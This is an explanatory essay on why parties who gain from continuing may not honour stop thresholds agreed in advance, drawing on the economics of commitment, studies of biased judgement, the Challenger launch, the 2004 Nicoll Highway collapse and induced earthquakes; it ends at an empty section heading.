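# Stop thresholds agreed in advance, when the party that gains from continuing decides whether to stop

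## What a stop threshold is, and why the party that set it may not obey it

A stop threshold is a value of some measured quantity, fixed in advance, at which work should stop. Tunnelling contractors set one for the movement of nearby buildings, operators of deep wells for the size of the earthquakes they cause, and AI developers for the dangerous abilities that a model shows in tests. Agreeing on the value early is easier because nobody is yet losing money by stopping. But when a reading passes the value, the party that would lose money by stopping often decides whether to stop.

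Suppose a builder is about to dig a cellar against the neighbour's house. The neighbour's wall already has a crack, so before the digging starts the builder and the neighbour glue a gauge across it and agree on two limits. If the crack widens by 3 mm, the builder will check it twice a day. If it widens by 5 mm, the builder will stop, prop the wall, and not dig again until an engineer has seen it. Three weeks later the builder reads 5.2 mm on the gauge and has to decide whether to stop. A concrete delivery is due in the morning, the crew costs the same whether it digs or sits idle, and the wall looks fine.

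### The parts of a stop rule

This arrangement is a stop rule, and it has seven parts. The monitored quantity is the widening of the crack. The alert level, 3 mm, calls for closer watching but not for stopping. The stop threshold is 5 mm. The rule also needs someone to read the gauge and someone to decide what the reading means for the work, and here the same person does both. The action is to stop digging and prop the wall, and the restart condition is the engineer's visit. The restart condition is easy to forget, but without one the builder could stop for only an hour and still claim to have followed the rule.

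Civil engineers usually write the two levels as traffic-light colours. In the common practice that the trade magazine *Geotechnical News* (2012) described, green means proceed. Amber means measure more often, recheck the calculations, and start on contingency measures if the trend points to red. Red means stop work and halt the movement. Engineers set amber close to the movement that their design calculations predict, for example at 80% of a deliberately cautious estimate, so a reading above amber is a sign that the ground is moving more than their best estimate allowed. They set red by how much movement the neighbouring structure can tolerate. The magazine recommended treating these as two separate and unrelated scales. A better calculation of the expected movement is therefore a reason to shift amber but not red, because the structure's tolerance hasn't changed.

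The choice of quantity also involves a trade-off. The curvature that the ground forces on a building often causes the damage, but it has to be calculated from other readings, so the parties can dispute it. Settlement and tilt can be reported straight from the instruments, but they are less directly related to damage. *Geotechnical News* also advised the parties to agree before construction on what happens, and how fast, once a reading reaches a trigger, and suggested dropping any trigger that sets off no defined process.

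A stop rule can fail at five points:

1. Nobody measures the quantity. The gauge falls off and nobody glues it back.
2. Somebody misreads it, honestly or otherwise.
3. Somebody moves the threshold, as engineers did at the Nicoll Highway excavation in Singapore in 2004, where they recalculated the limits while the digging continued.
4. Somebody grants a waiver, which is permission to carry on in this one case although the threshold stays on the books.
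5. The decider knows the reading, accepts the threshold, and carries on anyway.

Only open defiance looks like a broken promise to an outsider. The other failures can leave records that show everyone following the rule. A builder who would be ashamed to keep digging at a reading of 5.2 mm when the limit is 5 mm might sincerely conclude that a wheelbarrow had knocked the gauge. So a remedy aimed only at defiance may just move the failure to an earlier point on the list. A nuclear reactor's automatic shutdown system, for example, deals with defiance very well because it removes the person from the decision, but it does nothing about a trip value that somebody set too high.

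### When the decider bears only part of the harm

One reason to continue is that others would bear most of the harm from a disaster. Suppose the decider would lose S = 40 by stopping (the units do not matter), and continuing carries a q = 2% chance of disaster. A disaster would do 5,000 of harm in total, of which the decider would bear D = 1,000.

| | Cost of stopping | Expected loss from continuing |
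|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 40 | 2% of 5,000 = 100 |
| The decider | 40 | 2% of 1,000 = 20 |

Stopping is worth 40 to society once the chance of disaster reaches 0.8%, but it isn't worth that much to the decider until the chance reaches 4%. Between those two figures, the decider gains by ignoring a threshold that is right for everyone else. The decider has made no mistake in its arithmetic, and it may have been honest when it agreed to the threshold.

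A penalty can close the gap. Let F be the penalty for continuing past the threshold, whether or not a disaster follows, and let p be the probability that somebody enforces it. The decider now stops only if

qD + pF ≥ S

With the numbers above, qD is 20 and S is 40, so pF has to reach 20. If the chance of enforcement is 10%, F must be 200, five times the cost of stopping. At a 50% chance, 40 is enough. At 1%, F would have to be 2,000, twice what the disaster itself would cost the decider. Many firms could not pay that much, and raising a fine beyond everything a firm owns does not deter it any further.

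So a lot depends on p, and p depends on who takes the readings. If the decider takes them and keeps the records itself, p is the chance that anyone else ever learns what the readings were.

The inequality also gives a usable definition of "binding". The decider here gains 20 by continuing (the 40 it saves less the 20 it expects to lose). A stop rule binds the decider if it would lose more than 20 by setting the rule aside, or if it cannot set the rule aside alone. Penalties are one way to make the rule binding. Liability or compulsory insurance could raise D, and at D = 2,000 the decider would stop without a penalty. People also stop more readily when S is lower, and there is some field evidence of this.

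*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) reports three months of observation at a water utility, where the lead researcher rode along with six repair crews. The crews stopped work often, usually to hand the job to another crew. They saw this as the best way to get the pipe fixed, not as a safety decision. Written safety procedures made crews consider stopping but seldom led them to stop, because the next crew would have met the same requirement at the same hole. The study covered only ten operators at one company, and a handover costs far less than shutting down a mine. Still, these crews stopped because they had another way to get the job done, which amounts to a low S.

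### A promise worth making and not worth keeping

Suppose now that the decider bears the entire harm of 5,000, so that its interests match society's. It can still have reason to break a stop rule it agreed to. For example, it may need a permit from an authority that does not trust anybody's estimate of q and grants permits only in exchange for a promise to stop at a very cautious threshold, where the chance of disaster is 0.5%. The permit is worth 30 to the decider if work runs to the end, risks included. There is a one-in-four chance that readings will ever pass the threshold. If they do, stopping would lose the decider 40 and save it an expected 25, a net loss of 15. The promise therefore lowers its expected gain by a quarter of 15, or 3.75, and is well worth making to get a permit worth 30.

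When the reading comes in, the decider already has the permit. It would now lose 40 by stopping and 25 by going on, so it goes on. If the authority can foresee this, it refuses the permit, and the decider loses a deal worth about 26 because its promise to stop wasn't credible. A decider in this position has a reason to want a binding commitment, but the decider that bears a fifth of the harm and needs nothing from anyone would rather not be bound.

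Economists call this time inconsistency, and the standard treatment is Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of its examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. Once houses exist, though, the government's best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. People know that, so they build, and the army engineers then put up the levees. If people believed the government would refuse to protect them, they would not build there. The same problem arises with patents. Inventors work because they expect protection, but once an invention exists, it is most efficient to let everybody copy it.

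Their general argument uses two periods. In the second period, a policymaker who is free to choose picks the best policy given what people did in the first. The best overall plan also takes into account how people's expectations of the second-period policy affected what they did in the first period. The policymaker who chooses freely ignores that effect, because by then the first period is over. The two plans coincide only if people's earlier decisions did not depend on the later policy or if those decisions made no difference to welfare. For a stop rule, the earlier decision is the authority's grant of the permit, and the later policy is what the decider does at 5.2 mm.

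In Kydland and Prescott's best-known application, the government is tempted to lower unemployment with a burst of unexpected inflation. People learn to expect it, and the country ends up with the inflation and the same unemployment as before. Kydland and Prescott were explicit that shortsightedness does not cause this, because the policymaker in their model weighs the whole future correctly at every step. Stokey (2003) stressed in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the result holds even in a society of identical households, so it does not require a clash of interests either.

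The remedy is to bind oneself in advance. Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), described a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and would like to free his victim, but fears that the victim will then talk to the police. The victim would gladly promise silence but has no way to make the promise credible. Schelling's solution is for the victim to give the kidnapper something he could use for blackmail. This makes the victim more vulnerable, but it also makes the promise credible. Jon Elster used Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast before they came within earshot of the Sirens, as the model for binding oneself against a later change of mind. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster came to doubt that the model applies to politics, because the people who write constitutions are mostly binding others. The same doubt applies to companies. The managers who sign a stop rule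 may have left by the time a reading passes the threshold, and their successors did not choose to be bound by it.

The mismatch of interests and the commitment problem tend to occur together. For example, an AI developer's safety framework is a published policy that ties capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability in a model) to safeguards, delays or halts. The framework can win the developer trust today, and the developer would bear only part of the harm if things went wrong. It matters which problem dominates, because a party that wants to be believed may volunteer for a penalty or an outside judge, but others will have to impose these on a party that merely passes its risks on to other people.

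### Judging the reading when you have a side

So far we have treated q as a known number, but on a building site it is an opinion, usually held by someone with a stake in it. Two lines of experiment are relevant to how far such opinions drift.

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students take part in a role-play about a company in decline. Some students chose which of two product lines, consumer or industrial, would get $10 million of extra development money, while others read that somebody else had chosen. They then saw five years of results, in which the chosen line had either recovered or kept losing money, and divided another $20 million between the two lines. Students gave the chosen line the most money when they had picked it themselves and it had failed. Staw called this escalating commitment. Applied to a stop rule, the finding suggests that the person who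 started a project is the wrong person to judge whether it has reached the stop threshold.

Attempts to replicate Staw's finding have had mixed results. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, reran the scenario in Polish with 365 people, about 50% more than in the original. Participants gave more money to lines that were doing well (p = 0.018). Whether they had made the first choice themselves made no detectable difference (p = 0.83), and neither did the combination Staw's result depends on, a bad outcome from one's own choice (p = 0.70). However, this version left out a step in which Staw's students wrote a short justification of their choice, and writing it may be part of what commits people. A preregistered attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025),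 found partial support.

Researchers also disagree about how to explain the effect when it does appear. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, in *Preference-based escalation*, argued that people who chose an option mostly like it, whereas people who inherit somebody else's choice are a mixture of those who like it and those who do not. On that reading, people put in extra money because they prefer the option, not because they need to justify themselves. If so, replacing the manager who began a project achieves little when the replacement likes it just as much. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989), in *An empirical test of Staw and Ross's prescriptions*, tested the advice to have one person start a project and another decide on it later, and found only conditional support.

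*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared ways of reducing people's commitment to a losing course, and making bad outcomes less threatening was among the most effective. A firm that punishes managers for a bad reading may therefore cause more digging. The penalty F has to apply to continuing past the threshold, not to reporting that the gauge has reached it.

There is better evidence on people who have been given a side. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues, 1995), pairs of people read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Before negotiating, each guessed what the judge had awarded and earned a bonus for coming within $5,000. They then had 30 minutes to settle, with legal fees added every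 five minutes. If they didn't settle, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

The experiment varied when participants learned which side they were on, as Autor (2006) explains in a lecture, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Some learned their side before they read the case. Others learned it only after they had read the case and written down their guess. Both groups had the same facts and the same incentives in the negotiation, so if they settled at different rates, the cause had to be how they had read the file. The researchers concluded that self-serving judgement was causing the failures to settle. Over the whole series of experiments, plaintiffs' guesses averaged almost twice those of defendants. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, traced the gap to selective weighing of the evidence.

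A follow-up study, *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), used the same case with 98 MBA students, who all knew their side from the start. About half of the pairs also had to list the weaknesses of their own case before guessing.

| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's guess minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
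| Legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

In the group's earlier work, merely telling people about the bias had no effect. Participants expected their opponent to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

The participants were students playing for small sums or course credit, and some may have guessed what the experimenters wanted, especially those who had just been asked to write out the weaknesses in their own case. Babcock and colleagues responded to the concern about inexperience by citing studies suggesting that seasoned trial lawyers and negotiators of teachers' contracts show the same bias. Stark and Milyavsky, who worked with 468 law students assigned to one side or the other, also described the bias as an established average tendency among lawyers. None of these studies involved a strain gauge, which leaves less room for interpretation than a court file. But where a reading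 does need interpreting, the order effect is a decent argument for fixing its meaning in advance. The argument is imperfect because the builder knows its own role from the first day.

### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke up on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had burned through a joint in one of its booster rockets that rubber rings, called O-rings, were supposed to seal. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, reconstructs the years before the accident and is the classic study of how a limit gradually weakens.

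The design allowed for no damage to the O-rings. Engineers found the first erosion after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They worked out how much erosion the ring could survive and judged the damage to be within that margin. Later flights came back with more erosion, and each time the engineers and managers responsible followed the official procedure and recorded the risk as acceptable. Vaughan named this the normalisation of deviance. Each accepted departure from the design became the baseline for judging the next, and nobody had to feel that they were breaking a rule. In the summer of 1985, after a flight on which a backup ring had eroded, NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, placed a formal stop on the joint, called a launch constraint, and then waived it flight after flight.

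A run of safe flights is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle mission. If each flight had carried a 2% chance of disaster, the chance of the first 24 all returning safely would have been about 62%.

On the evening before the launch, with a forecast well below freezing, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F (12°C), the joint temperature on the coldest launch so far. That flight had shown the worst leakage of gas past a ring. NASA managers attacked the reasoning, and Mulloy objected that the eve of a launch was no time to invent new launch criteria. Thiokol's managers conferred privately and reversed the recommendation. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that the usual burden of proof had been switched. Engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night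 they had to prove that it was not. In one telephone conference, the default had changed from stopping to launching. Mulloy's objection had some force, because although the 53°F limit was sensible, nobody had set it in advance, so it had no authority when it was needed.

Boisjoly blamed managers who overrode their engineers to please a customer. Vaughan thought it mostly mistaken to see the managers as calculating wrongdoers. The disagreement matters for the design of stop rules because a penalty works on people who know they are passing a threshold but hardly affects those who have sincerely convinced themselves that a wider one is acceptable. However, Vaughan's account explains a single case, chosen because it ended in disaster. Organisations also accept small departures that turn out to be harmless, and nobody investigates those, so the case cannot show how often normalised deviance leads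 to an accident.

### The case for discretion

People set thresholds before the work begins, when they know least about the ground, so some thresholds will be wrong. *Geotechnical News* gave one definition of the red trigger as a conservative estimate of the point at which a structure is likely to become unfit for normal use, which is well short of collapse. Most crossings of such a threshold will therefore have no serious consequences. Stopping each time is expensive, and a crew that has stopped several times for nothing learns to see the gauge as a nuisance.

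Sometimes the new evidence is real, and the wheelbarrow did knock the gauge. Kydland and Prescott noted that a rule can allow for uncertainty by making the action depend on what people observe, so the builder and the neighbour could have written in a second gauge and a procedure for when the two disagree. That would cover only the surprises somebody thought of. Havinga and colleagues described a long-running argument in safety research on this point, between those who see a procedure as the boundary of safe work and those who see it as an aid to judgement that cannot replace it. Kydland and Prescott's argument for rules also applies only where somebody's earlier decision depended on the promise. If nobody relied on the threshold, and the decider would bear all the harm, their argument gives no reason to bind the decider.

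Using the earlier numbers, suppose some crossings of the threshold are serious, with a 2% chance of disaster, and others are near-false alarms, with a 0.3% chance. Stopping for a serious crossing avoids an expected loss of 100 at a cost of 40, so society gains 60. Stopping for a near-false alarm avoids an expected loss of only 15 at the same cost, so society loses 25. The decider who bears a fifth of the harm would continue in both cases. A rule that forces a stop at every crossing does better than this decider if more than about three in ten crossings are serious, and worse if fewer are.

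Someone who could tell the two kinds of crossing apart and lost nothing by stopping would do better than both. The neighbour's engineer might be that person, but the engineer visits once a week, while the builder is there every day and knows the wall.

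## The Nicoll Highway excavation, 2004: limits recalculated while digging continued

On 20 April 2004 about 110 metres of a railway excavation beside the Nicoll Highway in Singapore caved in and killed four people. The builder had monitoring instruments and limits for their readings. When the walls moved past those limits, engineers recalculated how far they expected the walls to move and raised the limits, and digging continued. This happened twice on the stretch that collapsed.

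### How the walls stayed apart

The Land Transport Authority (LTA), the public body that owned the project, hired a joint venture of Nishimatsu, a Japanese firm, and Lum Chang, a Singaporean one, to design and build a tunnel for a new metro line. The contract was worth $158 million, according to ENR's *Slow-Moving Collapse Probe Still Has Not Assigned Blame*. The plan was to dig a trench 20 metres wide and 33 metres deep, build the tunnel inside it, and fill the trench back in. The ground was mostly soft marine clay with a shear strength of 20 to 40 kilopascals, according to Ng (2021) in *Revisiting Lessons Learned from the Nicoll Highway Collapse*. Light finger pressure can mould clay like that. Builders in Singapore had dug metro stations in such ground since the early 1980s, but only to depths of about 20 metres.

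Before digging, crews cast a concrete wall in the ground along each side of the planned trench. As they dug, they fitted levels of steel struts across the trench, one below another, to hold the walls apart. Most struts pressed against a waler, a horizontal steel beam that spreads the force along the wall. Crews had also injected cement grout into the clay to form two slabs that braced the walls. The upper slab was in the way of the dig, so after installing the ninth level of struts, workers had to remove it, transferring its load to the struts.

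The most important instruments here are inclinometers and strain gauges. An inclinometer is a pipe set in or just behind the wall. A technician lowers a probe that measures the pipe's tilt at each depth, and adding up the tilts from the bottom gives the wall's sideways movement. Plotting that movement against depth also shows how sharply the wall is bending. Strain gauges measure how much a steel strut has shortened, which gives the force in it. The site had one inclinometer on each side of the stretch that failed, and the monitoring system reported strut forces every hour.

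### What the limits were supposed to set off

The limits came in three steps. *The Incident at the MRT Circle Line Worksite*, an interim report by the Committee of Inquiry from September 2004, calls them the trigger, design and allowable levels. Endicott (2013), in *Case Histories of Failure of Deep Excavation*, calls them alert, action and alarm. The trigger level is an alert level in the sense used so far. A reading above the design level means the structure is behaving in a way its designers did not assume, and the committee said this should lead to a proper review of the design. The allowable level is the nearest thing to a stop threshold. The committee wanted senior managers to suspend or stop work when readings exceeded the levels set in advance, and not to resume until the risk had come down.

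Endicott identifies two gaps in these limits that would have remained even if everyone had respected them. The limit on the wall applied to its greatest movement, which matters for the road and buildings nearby, but not to how sharply the wall was bending, although too much bending breaks it. The limits on the struts covered only overload. The lowest was 50% of the design force, so a strut could lose nearly all its force and stop supporting the wall without setting off any warning.

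### Fitting a model to the movement

Engineers rarely know soft ground well enough to predict exactly how it will behave. Karl Terzaghi and Ralph Peck, two of the founders of soil mechanics, proposed the observational method as a way to build safely despite this uncertainty. Engineers design for the conditions they think likely, measure what happens, and change the design if the ground turns out worse, using remedies prepared in advance.

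Back analysis is a normal part of this. If a wall has moved more than the model predicted, the engineers adjust inputs such as soil strength until the model reproduces the measured movement, then use it to predict the next stage of digging. When done well, back analysis lets them base their predictions on evidence from the site rather than a guess about the ground.

The difficulty is that several different faults can produce the same movement. Take a trench with a single strut, and let F be the force that the ground puts on the strut and k the strut's stiffness. The gap between the walls then closes by

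u = F / k

Suppose the designers expect a force F of 1,000 kilonewtons and a stiffness k of 100 kilonewtons per millimetre. The gap should then close by 10 mm. They expect the next stage of digging to raise the force by half, so they predict a total closure of 15 mm by the end of that stage and make that the limit. The gap has already closed by 20 mm.

| | Force F | Stiffness k | Movement now | Predicted at the end |
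|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 1,000 | 100 | 10 mm | 15 mm |
| Weaker soil pushes harder | 2,000 | 100 | 20 mm | 30 mm |
| The strut's connection is giving way | 1,000 | 50 | 20 mm | 30 mm |

Both adjusted models fit the 30 mm movement perfectly, so an engineer cannot choose between them from the movement alone. A strain gauge on the strut can distinguish them, because the force should be near 2,000 if one model is right and near 1,000 if the other is.

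If the engineers now raise the limit to 30 mm, a reading that was 5 mm over the limit is 10 mm under it. The same happens with any reading. If the wall has moved by m and the next stage multiplies the movement by some g greater than 1, the refitted model predicts gm, which is always more than m. A limit reset to the latest prediction will therefore always be higher than the reading that exceeded the old limit. The calculation does not test whether the wall and struts can survive a movement of gm. For that reason, *Geotechnical News* recommended keeping the red trigger separate from the predicted movement.

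### Two revisions on one stretch of wall

The stretch that failed had a wall design that the engineers called Type M3. Iwasaki (2011), in *A Case Study of Observational Method for a Failed Geotechnical Excavation*, Endicott and the trade magazine Tunnels & Tunnelling between them give this sequence:

- **26 September 2003.** Digging starts at M3.
- **January 2004.** The ground beside the highway has sunk by about 10 cm, and it now begins to sink faster. At around this time a professor warns that the designers have used the wrong soil model at two other places on the project. The LTA's senior technical staff agree, but senior managers do nothing.
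- **February.** Walers buckle on a neighbouring section, and the builder adds pieces of steel channel to strengthen the connections. An expert for the LTA says that the design underestimates wall movement. The builder disagrees.
- **February and March.** The struts at levels 7 and 8 lose most of the force that crews jacked into them at installation.
- **Late March to 20 April.** The walls keep closing in, but the force in the instrumented level 7 strut first stays flat and then falls.
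- **17 April.** Technicians take a set of inclinometer readings. That evening workers start to break out the upper grout slab.
- **20 April, 1 pm.** The south wall has moved by more than 400 mm.

During the excavation, the wall movement passed the alarm level, and engineers relaxed the level twice, each time based on a back analysis. Both analyses matched the wall's greatest movement but not its curvature, which by then showed that the wall had yielded in bending. To match the movement, the engineers had reduced the soil strength in the model so that the ground pushed harder. That raised the calculated forces in the struts while the measured forces were falling. In the toy example, this is like picking the second row when the strut gauge reading matched the third. According to Endicott, a correct back analysis would have shown that something was wrong with the struts.

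Iwasaki derives a limit in another way, from the upper grout slab that the two walls were squeezing. Laboratory tests that Nishimatsu published in 2008 suggest that such grout fails when compressed by about 2% of its length. The trench was 19.85 metres wide, so 2% is about 40 cm. A safety factor of two gives a limit of 20 cm for the two walls' combined inward movement.

| At the level of the upper slab | South wall | North wall | Total | Share of the width |
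|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the sixth level of struts | 12 cm | 8 cm | 20 cm | 1.0% |
| After the eighth level | 25 cm | 10 cm | 35 cm | 1.8% |

By this calculation, the walls reached the limit when workers still had three levels of struts to install before touching the slab. Iwasaki thinks this was the time to add struts or strengthen more of the soil. The limit relies on hindsight, since the test results came out four years after the collapse. But it is an example of a threshold based on the structure, and recalculating the expected movement doesn't change the 2% at which the grout fails.

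### 20 April 2004

At about 8 a.m., site staff saw walers buckling at the ninth level. Shortly after 9 a.m., one of the struts at that level failed where it met its waler. The site engineer checked the computer and was reassured because the strut forces were below their alarm levels. But the system had no lower limit, so a strut that was barely holding the wall set off no alarm. The level 9 strut with gauges on it had lost 80% of its intended starting force within an hour of installation, and it never carried more than 35% of its design force.

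A crew began pouring concrete into the buckled walers to stiffen them. As the buckling got worse, they abandoned the ninth level and moved to the eighth, which was carrying the load the ninth had shed. For about six hours, people on the site heard loud metallic thuds from the struts. At around 3 pm a waler at the eighth level buckled too, and somebody gave the order to evacuate. Half an hour later the walls collapsed inward.

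The collapse killed Heng Yeow Pheow, Liu Rong Quan, Vadivil Nadeson and Tan Lock Yong, an LTA officer. Rescuers never recovered Heng's body. Part of the six-lane highway, three cranes and two site offices fell into the hole, and a broken gas line exploded. No motorists were caught in the collapse, because traffic lights further up the road had only just turned green and the drivers had time to stop.

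The Chief Inspector of Factories issued a stop-work order later that day, after the excavation had collapsed. Inspectors who then visited the LTA's other deep excavations found evacuation plans and regular drills, but no clear guidance on what should trigger an evacuation.

### Telling an honest revision from a self-serving one

The Singapore government's *Committee of Inquiry Concludes String of Critical Design Errors Caused Collapse* (2005) includes the committee's summary of its final report, which lists two significant contributory factors, "abuse of the back analyses" and poor monitoring. The committee accepted back analysis as a tool if engineers do it properly and in good faith, but objected to "a curve fitting exercise for the purpose of justifying the continuation of work".

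Purposes are hard to see from outside, and as the experiments on escalation of commitment suggest, people may not see their own. It is easier to ask how likely the calculation was to come out the other way. Suppose a wall has passed its limit, and a neutral engineer puts the chance that it is in real trouble at 30%. The builder runs a back analysis, and it supports a higher limit. If the analysis would do that for 90% of sound walls but only 20% of failing ones, the chance of trouble falls to

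(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 9%

If it would support a higher limit whatever the state of the wall, the chance of trouble is still 30%. The builder has learned nothing and has a new number to work to. So a revision deserves trust only to the extent that a failing wall would probably not have passed it. Four questions help to establish that:

1. Does the new model fit all the relevant readings, including those that are still within their limits?
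2. Has anyone learned something new about what the structure can bear, or only about how far it is likely to move?
3. Did the engineers write down, before they ran the calculation, which result would stop the work?
4. Does the new model predict the next readings, and does a second overrun count against the model?

The M3 revisions fail on the first question because the models missed both the curvature and the strut forces. They fail on the second because the engineers permitted more movement when they expected more. The third matters because the committee reported that all the experts agreed that, based on the second back analysis, work at M3 should not have gone on. The engineers used that analysis to continue. On the fourth, the need for a second revision was evidence that the first had gone wrong.

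Digging during the calculation makes all this worse. By the time the new limit arrives, the trench is deeper and the wall is under more load than when the readings were taken.

A team can fail these questions without any bad intent. Richard Davies, a consultant whom the LTA appointed to investigate the collapse, told a meeting of British engineers that the builder's people had "only tweaked parameters" in a model that was unsatisfactory from the start. Endicott generally attributes failures like this to putting people without enough skill on the job. Failing the test doesn't show whether the cause was incompetence or self-interest, but engineers don't need to know which it was to decide whether to accept a new limit. The test can also be too strict, because gauges do break and few models fit every reading on a large site. An engineer who wants to leave out a reading that doesn't fit should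 therefore have to show that the gauge is faulty by some check other than its disagreement with the model.

### Who could have stopped the work

The Committee of Inquiry called the absence of a stop-work order a critical safety failure, and said such an order must be "an exercisable and realistic option". Several people were in a position to stop the dig. The builder controlled the site, and the LTA had an officer in overall charge of the contract, whom the committee held primarily accountable for the failure to stop. But the chain of command was unclear, and the committee's interim report described a gap in decision-making that left people on the site uncertain during the crisis.

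The people who could have acted as a check were also too close to the project. Singapore's building rules required a "qualified person" to supervise the structural work. The LTA appointed one of its own staff, who was also the project director and had a schedule to keep. The LTA also had its own building control unit, so the owner, supervisor and regulator all belonged to one organisation. On the builder's side, the subcontractor that installed the grout slabs also ran the instruments on the walls those slabs were bracing, and both instrument firms worked for the builder. The general problems with this arrangement come up again with the Brumadinho dam.

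All of them were in a hurry. The builder was due to hand over the site to the track-laying contractor within four weeks, and Endicott describes an effort to fit two months' work into one. In the terms used earlier, S was large and immediate, but the loss from being wrong was much larger. The LTA abandoned the tunnel and the adjoining station, and its officials expected the recovery to add two years to the schedule.

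### Was the limit beside the point?

The committee traced the collapse to two design errors. One was the soil model, which overestimated the strength of the clay. Davies says it overstated the strength by about 50% and halved the calculated bending in the wall. Endicott puts the strength error nearer 18%, but agrees that the model predicted only about half the movement it should have. The other error was in the connections between struts and walers. This error, together with departures from the design during construction, left the connections about half as strong as they needed to be. On this view, bad engineering made the collapse inevitable, and the argument over limits is secondary.

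I don't think that follows.

A stop threshold is useful because designs can be wrong. If a model predicts half the actual wall movement, the readings will be about twice as large as predicted, so the overruns at M3 were a direct result of the first error. Stopping to find out why the walls had moved so far could have exposed that error while there was still time to add support.

David Hight, an expert appointed by Nishimatsu, argued at the same meeting that the design errors did not make the collapse inevitable. The connections at level 9 had yielded when the dig passed beneath them, but the forces in the lower struts then barely changed until the collapse began. Hight concluded that something else must have triggered the collapse, probably vertical movement between the walls and the posts supporting the struts, which would have pushed the weak connections sideways. If so, the steady growth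 in wall movement would still have given warning, but a limit on strut force would not.

The interim report also found errors in the strut force readings on which both the builder and the LTA had relied, so Endicott's percentages may not be exact. However, Davies and Hight, who worked for opposing sides, both accepted the trends in the forces as correct, and those trends were enough to contradict the back analyses. The inclinometer readings may have understated the wall's movement. They are calculated on the assumption that the bottom of the pipe stays still, but Iwasaki thinks it had moved on the north side.

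A question from Duncan Nicholson, an engineer at Arup, raised a harder problem for strict limits. Around 70% of the project's 31 inclinometers, or about 22, had shown more movement than predicted, but only one stretch collapsed. A rule that stopped work wherever movement exceeded the prediction would have halted most of the project. But such widespread excess movement also suggests that the model was wrong along the whole route. Davies had told another questioner that only the stretch that failed had shown large movements. An early review of the model, with a firm stop based on what the structure could bear, would have interrupted the work far less often than a stop every time movement exceeded the prediction.

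### Penalties and reforms

The committee recommended prosecuting Nishimatsu, three of its staff and the LTA's qualified person. Nishimatsu faced a maximum fine of S$200,000 on each of two charges, well under 1% of the value of the contract. Its three staff faced fines of up to S$200,000 or a year in prison on each charge, and the qualified person faced a fine of up to S$10,000 or six months in prison. The courts later fined all five. The company was charged with failing to keep the site sound and safe, not with digging past a limit, and only after people had died. In the earlier inequality, these penalties add a little to D, the decider's share of a disaster, and almost nothing to F, the penalty for continuing that applies whether or not a disaster follows.

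The government accepted the findings, Tunnels & Tunnelling reported, and reforms followed in addition to the fines. The LTA began to appoint the instrument contractors itself instead of leaving that to the builder. The committee advised the LTA to hire an outside supervising engineer and strongly discouraged giving the role to the project director. New LTA procedures made the supervising engineer independent of the contractor, and the national building authority took over from the LTA's own building control unit. Engineers also had to set separate limits for each stage of the dig. Under a single limit for the whole job, a wall can move as far as the limit allows when the dig is only half done, before anyone has to react.

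Site staff also had to report any reading above its trigger value immediately to a committee of senior and project staff. A site team could no longer keep a bad reading to itself, which makes it more likely that somebody will act on it. But the committee, which included people responsible for delivering the project, was tasked with reviewing the reading and following it up, and it still decided whether to stop work.

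## Earthquake limits at Pohang, Preston New Road and Groningen: three different deciders

After the Nicoll Highway collapse, the people who had to deliver a project in Singapore still decided whether to stop digging. Limits on man-made earthquakes show what happens when other parties decide. At Pohang in South Korea, the developers of a geothermal plant applied their own stop rule. At Preston New Road in England, a public regulator enforced one against a shale gas company. At Groningen in the Netherlands, the government set the limits on a gas field and collected most of the profit. Earthquakes damaged houses at all three places, and the one at Pohang killed a person.

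### How pumping and gas extraction cause earthquakes

A fault is a fracture between two blocks of rock that forces in the Earth's crust are trying to slide past each other. Friction holds the blocks still until the sliding stress, τ, becomes too large. The fault slips when

τ > μ(σ − p)

Here σ is the pressure squeezing the two sides of the fault together, p is the pressure of the water in the fault, and μ is a friction coefficient, about 0.6 for many rocks. Water under pressure pushes the sides apart, so pumping water in weakens the fault. Suppose σ is 100 megapascals, p is 40 and τ is 34. Friction can resist 0.6 × (100 − 40) = 36, which is more than τ, so the fault holds. If pumping raises p by 5, friction can resist only 33, and the fault slips. This small change in pressure can set off an earthquake that releases strain built up over thousands of years.

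Geothermal developers pump water into hot rock to force open a network of cracks between two wells, because the rock is otherwise too tight for water to flow through. After this step, called stimulation, cold water can go down one well and come up hot from the other. In Stanford's *Lessons from Pohang*, the geophysicist William Ellsworth explains that the opening cracks make tiny earthquakes, which become a problem when they get too big. Shale gas companies fracture, or frack, rock in much the same way to release gas.

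Gas extraction lowers the pressure in the rock, which by the formula above should make faults stronger. But it also makes the sandstone compact, because the gas had been helping to support the weight of the rock above. Where a fault has shifted the sandstone layer, the two sides compact unevenly, which raises τ until the fault slips.

Neither process ends when the operator stops. Pressure spreads slowly, and seismologists often estimate how far it has got after a time t from

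r = √(4πDt)

where D measures how easily pressure moves through the rock. With a D of 0.01 square metres per second, pressure takes about eight days to reach a fault 300 metres from the well. A crew that pumps for five days and then stops has three quiet days before the pressure arrives. In a gas field, the pressure differences between one part and another can take years to even out after the last well closes.

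### How far below the feared earthquake a limit has to be

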